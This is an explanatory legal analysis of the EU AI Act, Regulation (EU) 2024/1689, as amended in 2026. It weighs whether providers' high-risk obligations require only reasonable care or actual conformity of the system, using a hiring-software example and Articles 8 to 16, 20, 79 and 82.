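# The EU AI Act as a duty of care: do its obligations come down to showing that reasonable precautions were taken?

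## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In the summer of 2026 the EU moved several of the dates with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and adds separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Many of these requirements depend on words like "appropriate" and "acceptable", which leaves open whether a careful company has broken the Act if its system still causes harm.

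Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. It tests the software for bias, fixes what it finds and keeps good records. A year later, an employer notices that the software has been marking down qualified applicants over fifty, for a reason the tests didn't detect. On a duty-of-care reading of the Act, the company has complied if it can show that it took reasonable precautions. On a conformity reading, it has complied only if the software met the Act's requirements, whatever precautions it took.

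### Effort and outcome

French lawyers, and others in the civil-law tradition, standardly describe this kind of disagreement by distinguishing obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of means. She owes the patient skill and effort rather than a cure, so the patient's death alone is not a breach. A carrier has an obligation of result. If the parcel never arrives, the carrier is in breach even if the driver was careful, though it can usually escape liability by proving that something wholly outside its control, such as a flood, destroyed the parcel. The practical difference is mainly in what the claimant must prove. The patient's family has to show that the doctor did something wrong, while the parcel's owner only has to show that it wasn't delivered.

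Negligence, the nearest idea in English-speaking legal systems, is a failure to take reasonable care. Someone who sues for it must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful person in the same position would have done, and harmed them as a result. Courts judge the defendant's conduct rather than their intentions, so honest effort is not enough, and a defendant who took reasonable care wins however bad the outcome.

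The duty-of-care reading applies the test of reasonable conduct to the AI Act, usually in its corporate form, due diligence. The company must find, reduce and monitor risks through an organised process, and be able to show that it did. The conformity reading demands a system that meets the requirements, but such a system can still cause harm. Software with a declared accuracy of 95 per cent may conform even though it will get one case in twenty wrong. So the harm to the older applicants does not settle the question on either reading, although it is a good reason for an authority to investigate.

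### Who and what the Act covers

Most of the duties fall on providers. The definitions here come from Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a page from an online collection of education law that reproduces the amended text. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. This applies wherever the provider is based. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

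According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an employer becomes a provider under Article 25, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on high-risk software or substantially modifies it. An employer that repurposes an ordinary text-analysis tool to rank applicants also becomes a provider. The Act does not cover military and national-security systems, or systems built solely for scientific research.

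The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The lowest covers the many AI systems that pose little or no risk.

High-risk systems are the next category after the bans, and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The second is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out two conditions for this route, both of which must be met. The AI system must be a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must be of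 a kind that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. AI in a medical device is the usual example. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that judgement before selling the system.

The Act's transparency duties apply whatever the level of risk. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises them as requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system and that AI-generated content be labelled.

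General-purpose AI models have their own rules because a model that can perform many tasks has no single intended use to classify. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

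### The requirements for high-risk systems

The two readings differ mainly over Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. The outline below follows the wording in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

- Article 8 requires the system to comply with the articles after it, in the light of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.
- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life, with measures that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
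- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data on which the provider trains, validates and tests the system.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, ready before the system goes on sale.
- Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging events automatically.
- Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions that state its limits.
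- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, held consistently over the system's life.

Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets these requirements, correct it if it does not, run a quality management system, keep the documentation, and demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

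Deployers have different and fewer duties. They must take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform their workers before using such a system at work. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

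### The product-safety model

The Act's rules for high-risk AI take their structure from older EU product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and lifts.

Legislators set the requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations then work out the technical detail at the Commission's request. A standard they adopt on such a request is called a harmonised standard. Once a reference to it is published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made by a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show by other means that its product complies.

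A high-risk system undergoes a conformity assessment before sale, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. For many products, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment. Among Annex III systems, however, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, so the maker of the hiring software would assess its own product. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

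After sale, national market surveillance authorities check products and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. The provider must also keep monitoring its product through a system that collects experience from actual use.

This division of labour explains some of the Act's vagueness. When a law of this type requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", legislators expect a standard to supply the figure, or at least the method for setting it. The standards for AI are late, which was one of the official reasons for the 2026 delay.

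### The timetable

The dates below combine the amending law with Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement, including fines, against providers of general-purpose models |
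| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on sexual imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in Annex I products |

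As of December 2026, Articles 8 to 15 do not yet bind anyone, so any account of how authorities or courts will apply them is a prediction. The rules that already apply to companies are mainly the bans, the AI literacy duty, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk requirements even after those dates. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule applies to the type and model, not to each copy, so if the hiring company lawfully sells one licence in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Articles 8 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

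### What the 2026 amendment changed

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law amending the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including user/subject right* gives 29 June 2026, when the Council, where national governments sit, approved it. The European Parliament had voted on 16 June. The law's official title gives 8 July, when the presidents of the two institutions signed the text. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun to apply.

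The largest change was the delay of sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper cuts, but the verdict is about right for Articles 8 to 15. The amendment left Articles 8, 9 and 12 to 15 unchanged. It moved a provision on sensitive personal data from Article 10 into a new and broader Article 4a, which lets more companies process such data to detect bias, and it extended a simplified documentation form under Article 11 to somewhat larger firms. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's note, adds that the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models continued without interruption.

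Other changes were more substantial. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery no longer falls under the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, became the sole supervisor of many systems that companies build on their own models.

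The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The new version calls for measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. This makes it explicitly an obligation of means, which requires effort rather than a particular outcome. Articles 8 to 15 contain no such statement, and a defender of the conformity reading could argue that the legislators would have included one if they had wanted only effort there. The argument has limited force, since the original Article 4 was already qualified and the stated aim of the change was to spare smaller companies a burden.

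The ninth ban, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to any provider that sells a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also applies to the provider of a general image generator, but only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These conditions are much like negligence, but the safeguards must also "reliably prevent" the images. Under the recitals (the law's explanatory preamble), safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider who installed the usual filters in good faith would have trouble meeting that test if the filters plainly did not work.

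## The case that the Act asks for reasonable care

If an authority asks about the older applicants, the maker of the hiring software will want to answer that it complied because it was careful. The legal argument for that answer is roughly as follows.

1. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems come with qualifications. Providers must do what is appropriate, foreseeable, possible or in line with the state of the art, and courts use much the same ideas to decide whether someone was negligent.
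2. A system can meet the requirements and still carry some risk, so harm alone does not prove a breach.
3. Nobody can guarantee how a machine-learning system will behave. A law that demanded a guarantee would in effect ban the systems it sets out to regulate.
4. EU law should not burden companies more than its aims require. If a provision allows two readings, this principle of proportionality favours the one that a careful company can satisfy.

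No scholar appears to have defended the whole argument, so it has to be assembled from parts. The qualifications are in the Act itself. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares some of them to negligence law and also supports the points about remaining risk and proportionality. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which dealt with damages claims and never became law, called several of the Act's requirements duties of care. The point about guarantees has no particular author. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino have argued for a reasonableness test, but only for Article 9, and they wrote while the Act was still a draft.

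### The qualifying words

The table collects the main qualifications in Articles 8 to 15, from the amended text that Eduverse reproduces.

| Wording | Where | What it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| "generally acknowledged state of the art" | 8(1) | Compliance with all the requirements |
| "reasonably foreseeable" | 9(2)(a) | The risks, beyond those already known, that a provider must identify |
| "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | 9(2)(b), 13(3), 14(2) | The misuse that a provider must evaluate, warn about and plan oversight for |
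| "reasonably mitigated or eliminated" | 9(3) | The risks that Article 9 covers at all |
| "to the best extent possible" | 10(3) | How complete and free of errors the data must be |
| "appropriate" | 9(2)(d), 10(2), 13(1), 15(1), 15(5) | Risk measures, data practices, transparency, accuracy and security |
| "commensurate with the risks" | 14(3) | Human oversight |
| "as resilient as possible" | 15(4) | Resistance to errors and faults |

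Foreseeability has the clearest counterpart in negligence law, where a defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The Act extends the idea to misuse, which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. If the hiring company sells its software for ranking warehouse staff, it should expect some employers to try it on managers, but it need not expect one to use it for choosing tenants.

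This helps the company less than it might hope, because age bias is an obvious thing to look for in hiring software. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was, so the company can't argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Its better defence is that it tested for age bias by competent methods and missed this instance.

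The Act measures a company's methods against the state of the art, much as courts judge a doctor by what competent doctors knew at the time of the operation. A company is not at fault for missing what was discovered later, but a start-up can be at fault for never having heard of the usual tests for bias, just as a surgeon can be for failing to keep up with the journals.

The words "appropriate" and "commensurate" make the standard depend on the circumstances. So does negligence law, which requires more care where harm is likely or serious, and less where a precaution would be very burdensome and achieve little.

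"To the best extent possible" fits a standard of reasonable care less well. The phrase describes effort, and a civil lawyer would normally treat a promise of best efforts as an obligation of means. But negligence law requires only the precautions that a reasonable person would take, not every possible one. A provider might take reasonable care and still fall short of Article 10(3) if it could have made its data cleaner by spending more than any sensible competitor would. The same is true of "as resilient as possible". Both phrases support the view that the Act measures effort, but they suggest that it may require more effort than negligence law does.

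A few requirements, such as automatic logging in Article 12(1), have almost no qualification. A company that sells a system unable to log events is in breach even if it took great care over everything else. So the argument from wording covers most of the requirements, but not all.

### Teichmann's framework

Teichmann tries to explain the Act's vague terms with ideas from risk regulation, chiefly the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefit. A company may run risks in the middle band only if it has reduced them until any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Risks in the bottom band are so small that nobody need act on them. Teichmann places the practices the Act bans in the top band, high-risk systems in the middle band, and ordinary AI systems, such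 as spam filters, in the bottom band.

Teichmann draws the comparison with negligence when discussing misuse. A provider of a diagnostic tool, for example, should foresee that a busy doctor will rely on it too heavily, and should respond with design safeguards, limits on use or at least warnings. As Teichmann describes it, the test is what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given what people currently know about human behaviour and the setting. This "could be seen as importing a negligence standard into regulatory compliance", although the Act applies before anyone has been hurt.

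Teichmann expects authorities and courts to decide whether a provider's measures were "appropriate" by asking whether a competent actor in the field would have considered them suitable and sufficient. A company that did the minimum while its competitors did more might fail this test. Courts decide claims of professional negligence in a very similar way.

All this supports the duty-of-care reading, but Teichmann does not go as far as that reading needs. "Could be seen as" is cautious, and it concerns foreseeable misuse, not the requirements as a whole. More importantly, Teichmann gives two different answers where the readings differ, which is when a provider has done everything that current methods allow and a serious risk remains. In setting out the framework, Teichmann writes that a provider should not deploy such a system if the remaining risk is still unacceptable. Later, discussing an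 AI system that balances an electricity grid, Teichmann suggests that if nobody yet knows how to prevent some rare kind of outage, the provider might argue that the risk is as low as technology allows and therefore acceptable for now.

A careful provider loses under the first answer but may win under the second. The first is Teichmann's own account of what Article 9(5) requires, while the second is only something a provider "might argue", so the first probably deserves more weight. Teichmann also thinks that systematic discrimination that remains after all the provider's measures would probably be an unacceptable risk, because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. That would count against the hiring company, however good its testing was.

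### Risks that remain and guarantees nobody can give

The drafters plainly expected high-risk systems to carry some risk. Under Article 9(5), the risk that remains after the provider's measures must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider must, where appropriate, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. Under Article 14(2), human oversight is partly a safeguard against risks that persist despite the other requirements. The European Commission took the same view in 2022, when it explained why Europe would need liability rules as well as the AI Act. It wrote that safety rules reduce risks without removing them entirely, and that people will still suffer damage when one of the remaining risks materialises.

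That is true on both readings, but a law can allow some risk and still set a strict limit on how much. A limit on lead in drinking water allows a little lead, but a water company that exceeds the limit has broken the rule even if its engineers did their best.

The hiring company's software derived its rules for ranking people from past examples rather than from anyone at the company. Its developers can check the result only on a sample of cases, so they can measure how often it errs on that sample but cannot guarantee how it will treat an applicant whose career is unlike any in the data.

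Several provisions support the view that the Act requires only reasonable care. Article 9(8) requires providers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds", which suggests that legislators did not expect certainty. Article 9(2)(c) requires providers to evaluate risks that come to light through monitoring after sale, so legislators must have expected some problems to appear only then. Teichmann adds that the reference to the state of the art protects companies, since authorities should not expect what nobody can yet do.

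The argument is weakest where it claims that a duty of result would amount to a ban. That would be true if the law required correct behaviour in every case, but it could require a statistical result instead. The hiring company could be obliged to sell only software that, on a defined test, ranks equally qualified applicants over and under fifty within a few percentage points of each other. The company can check this before sale. Such a duty would keep only the systems that fail the test off the market.

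Someone defending the duty-of-care reading could answer that a test result holds only for the people in the test. Article 15(1) requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and over several years employers will use the software on applicants from other regions, industries and age groups. No developer can promise that its test results will hold for all of them. This supports the duty-of-care reading most strongly for performance over the system's lifetime, and least for features that a provider can verify before sale, such as a working stop button.

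### Proportionality

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, EU measures must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve their aims. When a provision allows more than one reading, EU courts prefer the reading consistent with the treaties and with general principles such as this one. The argument is that if reasonable precautions are enough to protect people, a rule that careful companies can still breach goes further than necessary.

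The Act itself calls for "an appropriate balance" in how providers carry out the requirements (Article 9(4)) and for oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate" (Article 14(4)). Teichmann interprets such phrases using ALARP, under which a provider must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under this test, a precaution that costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth would still be compulsory, which is again more demanding than ordinary negligence.

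Proportionality is probably the least decisive part of the case, because it compares a burden with an aim, and the Act's aim is ambitious. Article 1, as Eduverse reproduces it, sets that aim as "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. If requiring companies to achieve a result protects applicants better than requiring reasonable care, then reasonable care is not a less burdensome way of reaching the same aim. An authority can also respect proportionality later, by finding that a careful company has breached the Act but imposing a small fine or none.

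### The AI Liability Directive

The best official evidence that the Act's requirements are duties of care comes from a separate directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 and the EU never adopted. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning that they would pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. The Commission's milder proposal left national law to define fault and focused on what victims have to prove.

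The Commission was worried about cases where, for example, hiring software rejects a 54-year-old woman and she sues its maker for negligence. Even if she can show that the training data was poor, she also has to show that it caused her rejection, which hardly anyone outside the company could do.

The proposal offered her two kinds of help. A court could order the company to disclose evidence about the system, and if the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the duty that the evidence was meant to prove. She could also benefit from a presumption of causation, under Article 4. For this she had to establish three things:

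- the company was at fault, through a breach of a duty of care directly intended to prevent this type of damage;
- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the software's output;
- the output caused her damage.

The court would then presume that the company's fault led to what the software did, unless the company disproved it. The presumption would not apply if the company showed that she could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The directive would not have covered the case if a recruiter had treated the ranking as advice and made the decision personally.

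The Commission's description of fault matters for reading the AI Act. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system had to show a breach of the Act itself. The only breaches that counted were failures to meet the requirements on data (Article 10), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), and failure to correct or withdraw a defective system immediately. The list left out the duties on risk management (Article 9), documentation and logging, although courts had to take the provider's risk management into account when deciding whether it had met the listed requirements. The Commission gave the example that a provider's failure to file required documents would not help someone claiming for a physical injury.

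In July 2024, the Commission updated its proposal to match the final AI Act. The updated version (Council of the European Union, 2024) keeps the definition of a duty of care and the list of provider breaches, with new cross-references. So the Commission still described the Act's requirements this way after it knew their final wording.

By then the directive was in difficulty. Legislators had suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the file. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's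 prospects were poor before the summit. In May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission approved the withdrawal at a meeting on 16 July and it was published in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The dispute over AI liability has continued. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 in which Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues. Socialist and Green members want liability rules back. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, according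 to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The maker of a defective charger is liable however careful it was, so her comparison suggests a stricter regime than the one the Commission withdrew.

None of these objections concerned the description of the Act's requirements as duties of care, so the withdrawal does not count against that description. But because of the withdrawal, no legislature ever endorsed it.

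### From damages claims back to the Act

The Commission called these requirements duties of care, but a defender of the duty-of-care reading cannot infer from that name that they ask only for reasonable conduct. The directive defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" that EU or national law sets in order to prevent damage. The word "conduct" fits the reading, but the definition does not mention reasonableness, and a required standard can be exact. For example, someone who drives at 60 in a 50 zone has broken the speed limit, even if a faulty speedometer gave them every reason to think they were doing 48.

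In recital 24 of the proposal, the Commission observed that all national liability systems have duties of care based on some version of how a reasonable person should act. But that recital concerns areas that EU law has not harmonised. Two recitals later, the Commission included the requirements for high-risk AI among the matters that EU law does harmonise. It also stated that courts would have to establish a breach of those requirements under the AI Act's own rules, and the 2024 version repeats that the proposal "does not create or harmonise the duties of care". So the answer to whether Article 15 demands effort or a result has to come from Article 15 itself.

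Treating a breach as fault could even leave a careful company worse off. In many legal systems, breaking a safety statute counts as fault, or as strong evidence of it, without the court separately asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably. If the Act requires a result, a directive like this one would have let claimants prove fault by showing that the company didn't achieve it.

The proposal's instruction to consider the provider's risk management when deciding whether it had complied does give this reading some support, because it makes the provider's precautions relevant to compliance itself. The Commission explained that claimants would otherwise struggle to prove a breach, so it may have been thinking mainly of records that would count against a provider, such as a decision not to fix a known fault. But Article 8(1) of the AI Act as adopted contains a similar instruction, requiring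 that the risk management system "be taken into account" in ensuring compliance with the other requirements. The hiring company could rely on that instruction to have its testing considered, though not to have it treated as sufficient.

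## The case that the Act demands a compliant system, whatever care was taken

The conformity reading starts from Article 16, which lists what providers of high-risk systems must do. The first item, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, is to "ensure that their high-risk AI systems are compliant" with Articles 8 to 15. The software itself has to comply. If the hiring software falls short of a requirement, then on the ordinary meaning of these words the company has not ensured that it complies, even if the company tested it well.

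Two later items also support this reading. When an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that the system conforms, rather than that the provider was diligent. The provider must also affix the CE marking, which the Act defines as the provider's indication that the system conforms. That is a claim about the system, and it can be false however carefully the provider checked.

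The Act words the duty of deployers differently. Under Article 26(1), as Eduverse reproduces it, an employer must "take appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the software according to the instructions. An employer that trains and supervises its recruiters has probably complied even if one of them ignores the instructions. Article 16(a), which covers providers, does not mention measures, although the legislators evidently knew how to write a duty of effort.

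The Act is also more lenient about a provider's procedures than about its product. The 2026 amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets independent small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management, which previously only the very smallest firms could do. But this must not affect "the need for compliance with the requirements" for high-risk systems, so a start-up's system must still meet them even if its procedures are simpler than a multinational's.

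None of this is conclusive. If an "appropriate" level of accuracy is the level a reasonable provider would reach, "ensure" adds very little. So the conformity reading has to be tested against the individual duties.

### Three kinds of duty

The table sorts the main duties on providers by what an authority would have to establish in order to find a breach.

| Kind of duty | Examples | What the authority has to establish |
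|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no duties | Ability to log events (Article 12(1)); instructions for use (13(2)); CE marking (16(h)); registration in the EU database (16(i)) | Whether the item is missing |
| Performance duties | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15); effective human oversight (14); output that deployers can interpret (13(1)) | Whether the system falls below the required level |
| Process duties | Risk management (9); practices for handling data (10(2)); quality management (17) | Whether the provider failed to set up the process or to run it |

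A company can breach a yes-or-no duty without being careless or hurting anyone. Suppose the maker of the hiring software pays a reputable consultant to register it and receives a convincing confirmation, but the consultant never sent the form. Everyone at the company behaved sensibly and no applicant is worse off, but the company has still breached Article 16(i) because the software is not in the database. Under Article 26(8), a city council that plans to use the software and finds it unregistered must not use it. Article 83, which deals with "formal non-compliance", lets an authority order the company to fix a missing registration or CE marking without showing that the software is dangerous.

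This shows that the duty-of-care reading does not hold for the whole Act, but its defenders can concede the point and keep most of their view. The law also imposes formalities on professions that it judges by reasonable care. For example, a doctor who practises without a licence breaks the law even if she treats every patient well.

The performance duties matter much more, because they cover most of the ways a system might hurt someone. Article 15 requires systems to be designed so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and "appropriate" describes the level rather than the provider's effort. Similarly, reasonable engineers may disagree about what load is appropriate for a lift, but once the manufacturer has rated it for eight people, a lift that fails with seven aboard is defective, however hard the engineers worked.

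AI systems will often have a rating of this kind, because Article 15(3) requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose the hiring company declares 95 per cent, and an authority measures 88 per cent on the same kind of applicants. The company had relied on a supplier's test data, some of which the supplier had mislabelled, and sensible checks had missed the errors. The company is in breach on the conformity reading, because the software is less accurate than declared, but probably not on the duty-of-care reading. The difference between the readings is clearer here than in the case of the older applicants, where an authority would first have to decide how large a gap between age groups is too large.

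Where the provider has declared a figure, the conformity reading of Article 15 is the better one. A defender of the duty-of-care reading can reply that the Article is about how systems are "designed and developed", and that people can design only with the knowledge they have at the time. But the Article requires design "in such a way that" the system achieves the required level, so the natural way to judge the design is to see whether the system achieves it. Some scholars use the language of care for these duties. The introduction to Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a volume of conference papers from Trier, groups data governance and human oversight under "diligence obligations", but it uses the term as a label in an outline of chapters and does not argue for it.

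Article 14 is less clear. The provider can build a display that explains the ranking and a button that overrides it, but it can't make a recruiter use either. The result that Article 14 requires is therefore a system that people can oversee, and whether they do so is largely up to the employer.

Being careful is not quite enough even for process duties, which fit the duty-of-care reading most naturally because running a process is a kind of conduct. Article 9 requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. A small team of experts that argues about risks every morning and fixes whatever it finds, but writes nothing down, may be more careful than its competitors and still be in breach.

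Following a good process does not excuse a bad product either. Smuha and Yeung (2025) call the Act a form of "meta-regulation" in *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter that is mostly critical of the law. They mean that the law obliges companies to set up internal controls and gives them considerable discretion over the details, provided that they meet its binding objectives. On that description, the hiring company may choose how to look for bias and test for accuracy, but running its chosen controls does not by itself mean that it has met the objectives.

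### When a system fails after sale

Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This implies that a system can fail to conform before its provider finds out, which counts against the view that conformity just means having taken reasonable precautions. On that view, the careful company's software would conform until an employer reported its age bias, and then stop conforming even though nobody had changed the code.

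The conformity reading explains Article 20 more simply than the duty-of-care reading does. A defender of the duty-of-care reading can answer that what counts as careful depends on what a company knows, so selling the software on Tuesday would be worse conduct than selling it on Monday. "Has reason to consider" would also fit in a negligence case, where courts ask what the defendant ought to have noticed. But these words determine when the provider has to act. The provider has to notice a fact about the software, and that fact was the same on both days.

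If the provider does not act, or does not know that it should, a market surveillance authority can intervene. *Article 79*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure.

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act borrows its definition of such a risk from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which the possible harm must go beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" given the product's purpose and foreseeable use.
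2. The authority evaluates the system against all the Act's requirements, with particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must involve the national bodies that protect those rights.
3. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The deadline is at most 15 working days, or less if another product law sets a shorter one.
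4. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

At the first step, reasonableness is a measure of how much risk people should have to accept, not of how the company behaved. At the third step, the authority has no power to leave a non-compliant system as it is on the grounds that the company was careful.

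The notification in the fourth step has to state why the system did not comply. The Act lists four possible causes:

- the system is one that the Act bans;
- a high-risk system failed to meet the requirements;
- the harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitutes for them, had shortcomings;
- the system did not meet the transparency duties in Article 50.

The list does not include carelessness by the provider. Its entry on standards is especially hard to reconcile with a test of reasonable care. Following an officially recognised standard exactly is about the most careful thing a provider can do, and it creates a presumption of conformity. But if the standard turns out to be flawed, the authority can still find that the system does not comply, and the provider must then correct the system. The notification must include the provider's arguments, so the provider can put its precautions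 on record, but nothing in Article 79 makes those precautions a defence.

Someone who favours the duty-of-care reading could say that orders of this kind have nothing to do with blame. An order to recall a car model with faulty brakes determines what the maker must do next, but leaves open whether it was negligent or otherwise at fault when it sold the cars.

A recall order under Article 79 depends on a finding that the system fails the Act's requirements, and Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for ensuring that the system meets them. Together, the two articles leave little room to argue that a provider has complied with the Act if its system has not. The care a provider took is more likely to affect the fine than whether a breach is found.

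Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities cannot use it to enforce Articles 8 to 15 against hiring software until December 2027.

### Compliant systems that present a risk

Article 82 covers the opposite result, in which the authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but is still a risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 82*, the authority must first consult the relevant national body for fundamental rights, then require the company to take all appropriate measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk". The company must do this for every copy it has supplied in the EU. The member state informs the Commission, which consults the governments and companies involved and decides whether the measure was justified.

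At first sight, this is an extreme form of the conformity reading. Even if the hiring company persuaded the authority that it had tested properly, that its software reached every required level and that its paperwork was complete, it would still have to change the software.

Article 82 shows that compliance and safety are separate questions. This doesn't favour either reading, because both accept that a company can comply with the Act and still sell a system that causes harm.

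Article 82 may even support the duty-of-care reading. It applies to systems that comply with the whole Act and yet present a risk, which under the borrowed definition means more risk than is reasonable and acceptable. Complying with the Act includes meeting the rule in Article 9 that the remaining risk must be acceptable. It is hard to see how a system could meet that rule and still be too risky if the rule set an objective limit. This could happen if Article 9 only requires the provider to make a sound judgement on the information it has, because a sound judgement can turn out to be wrong. Courts dislike interpretations that leave a provision without effect, so this argument should be taken seriously.

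Defenders of the conformity reading have two replies. The first is that Article 82 would still serve a purpose on their reading, because it covers more than Article 9. It extends to "other aspects of public interest protection", which Article 9 does not mention, and to risks that the provider could not have reduced through design or information, which Article 9(3) arguably leaves out. The second is that the drafters did not write Article 82 with AI in mind. The EU's 2008 template for product laws contains a very similar article, which legislators have copied into one product law after another, including the rules for lifts. It would therefore be unwise to infer much from Article 82 about what Article 9 means.

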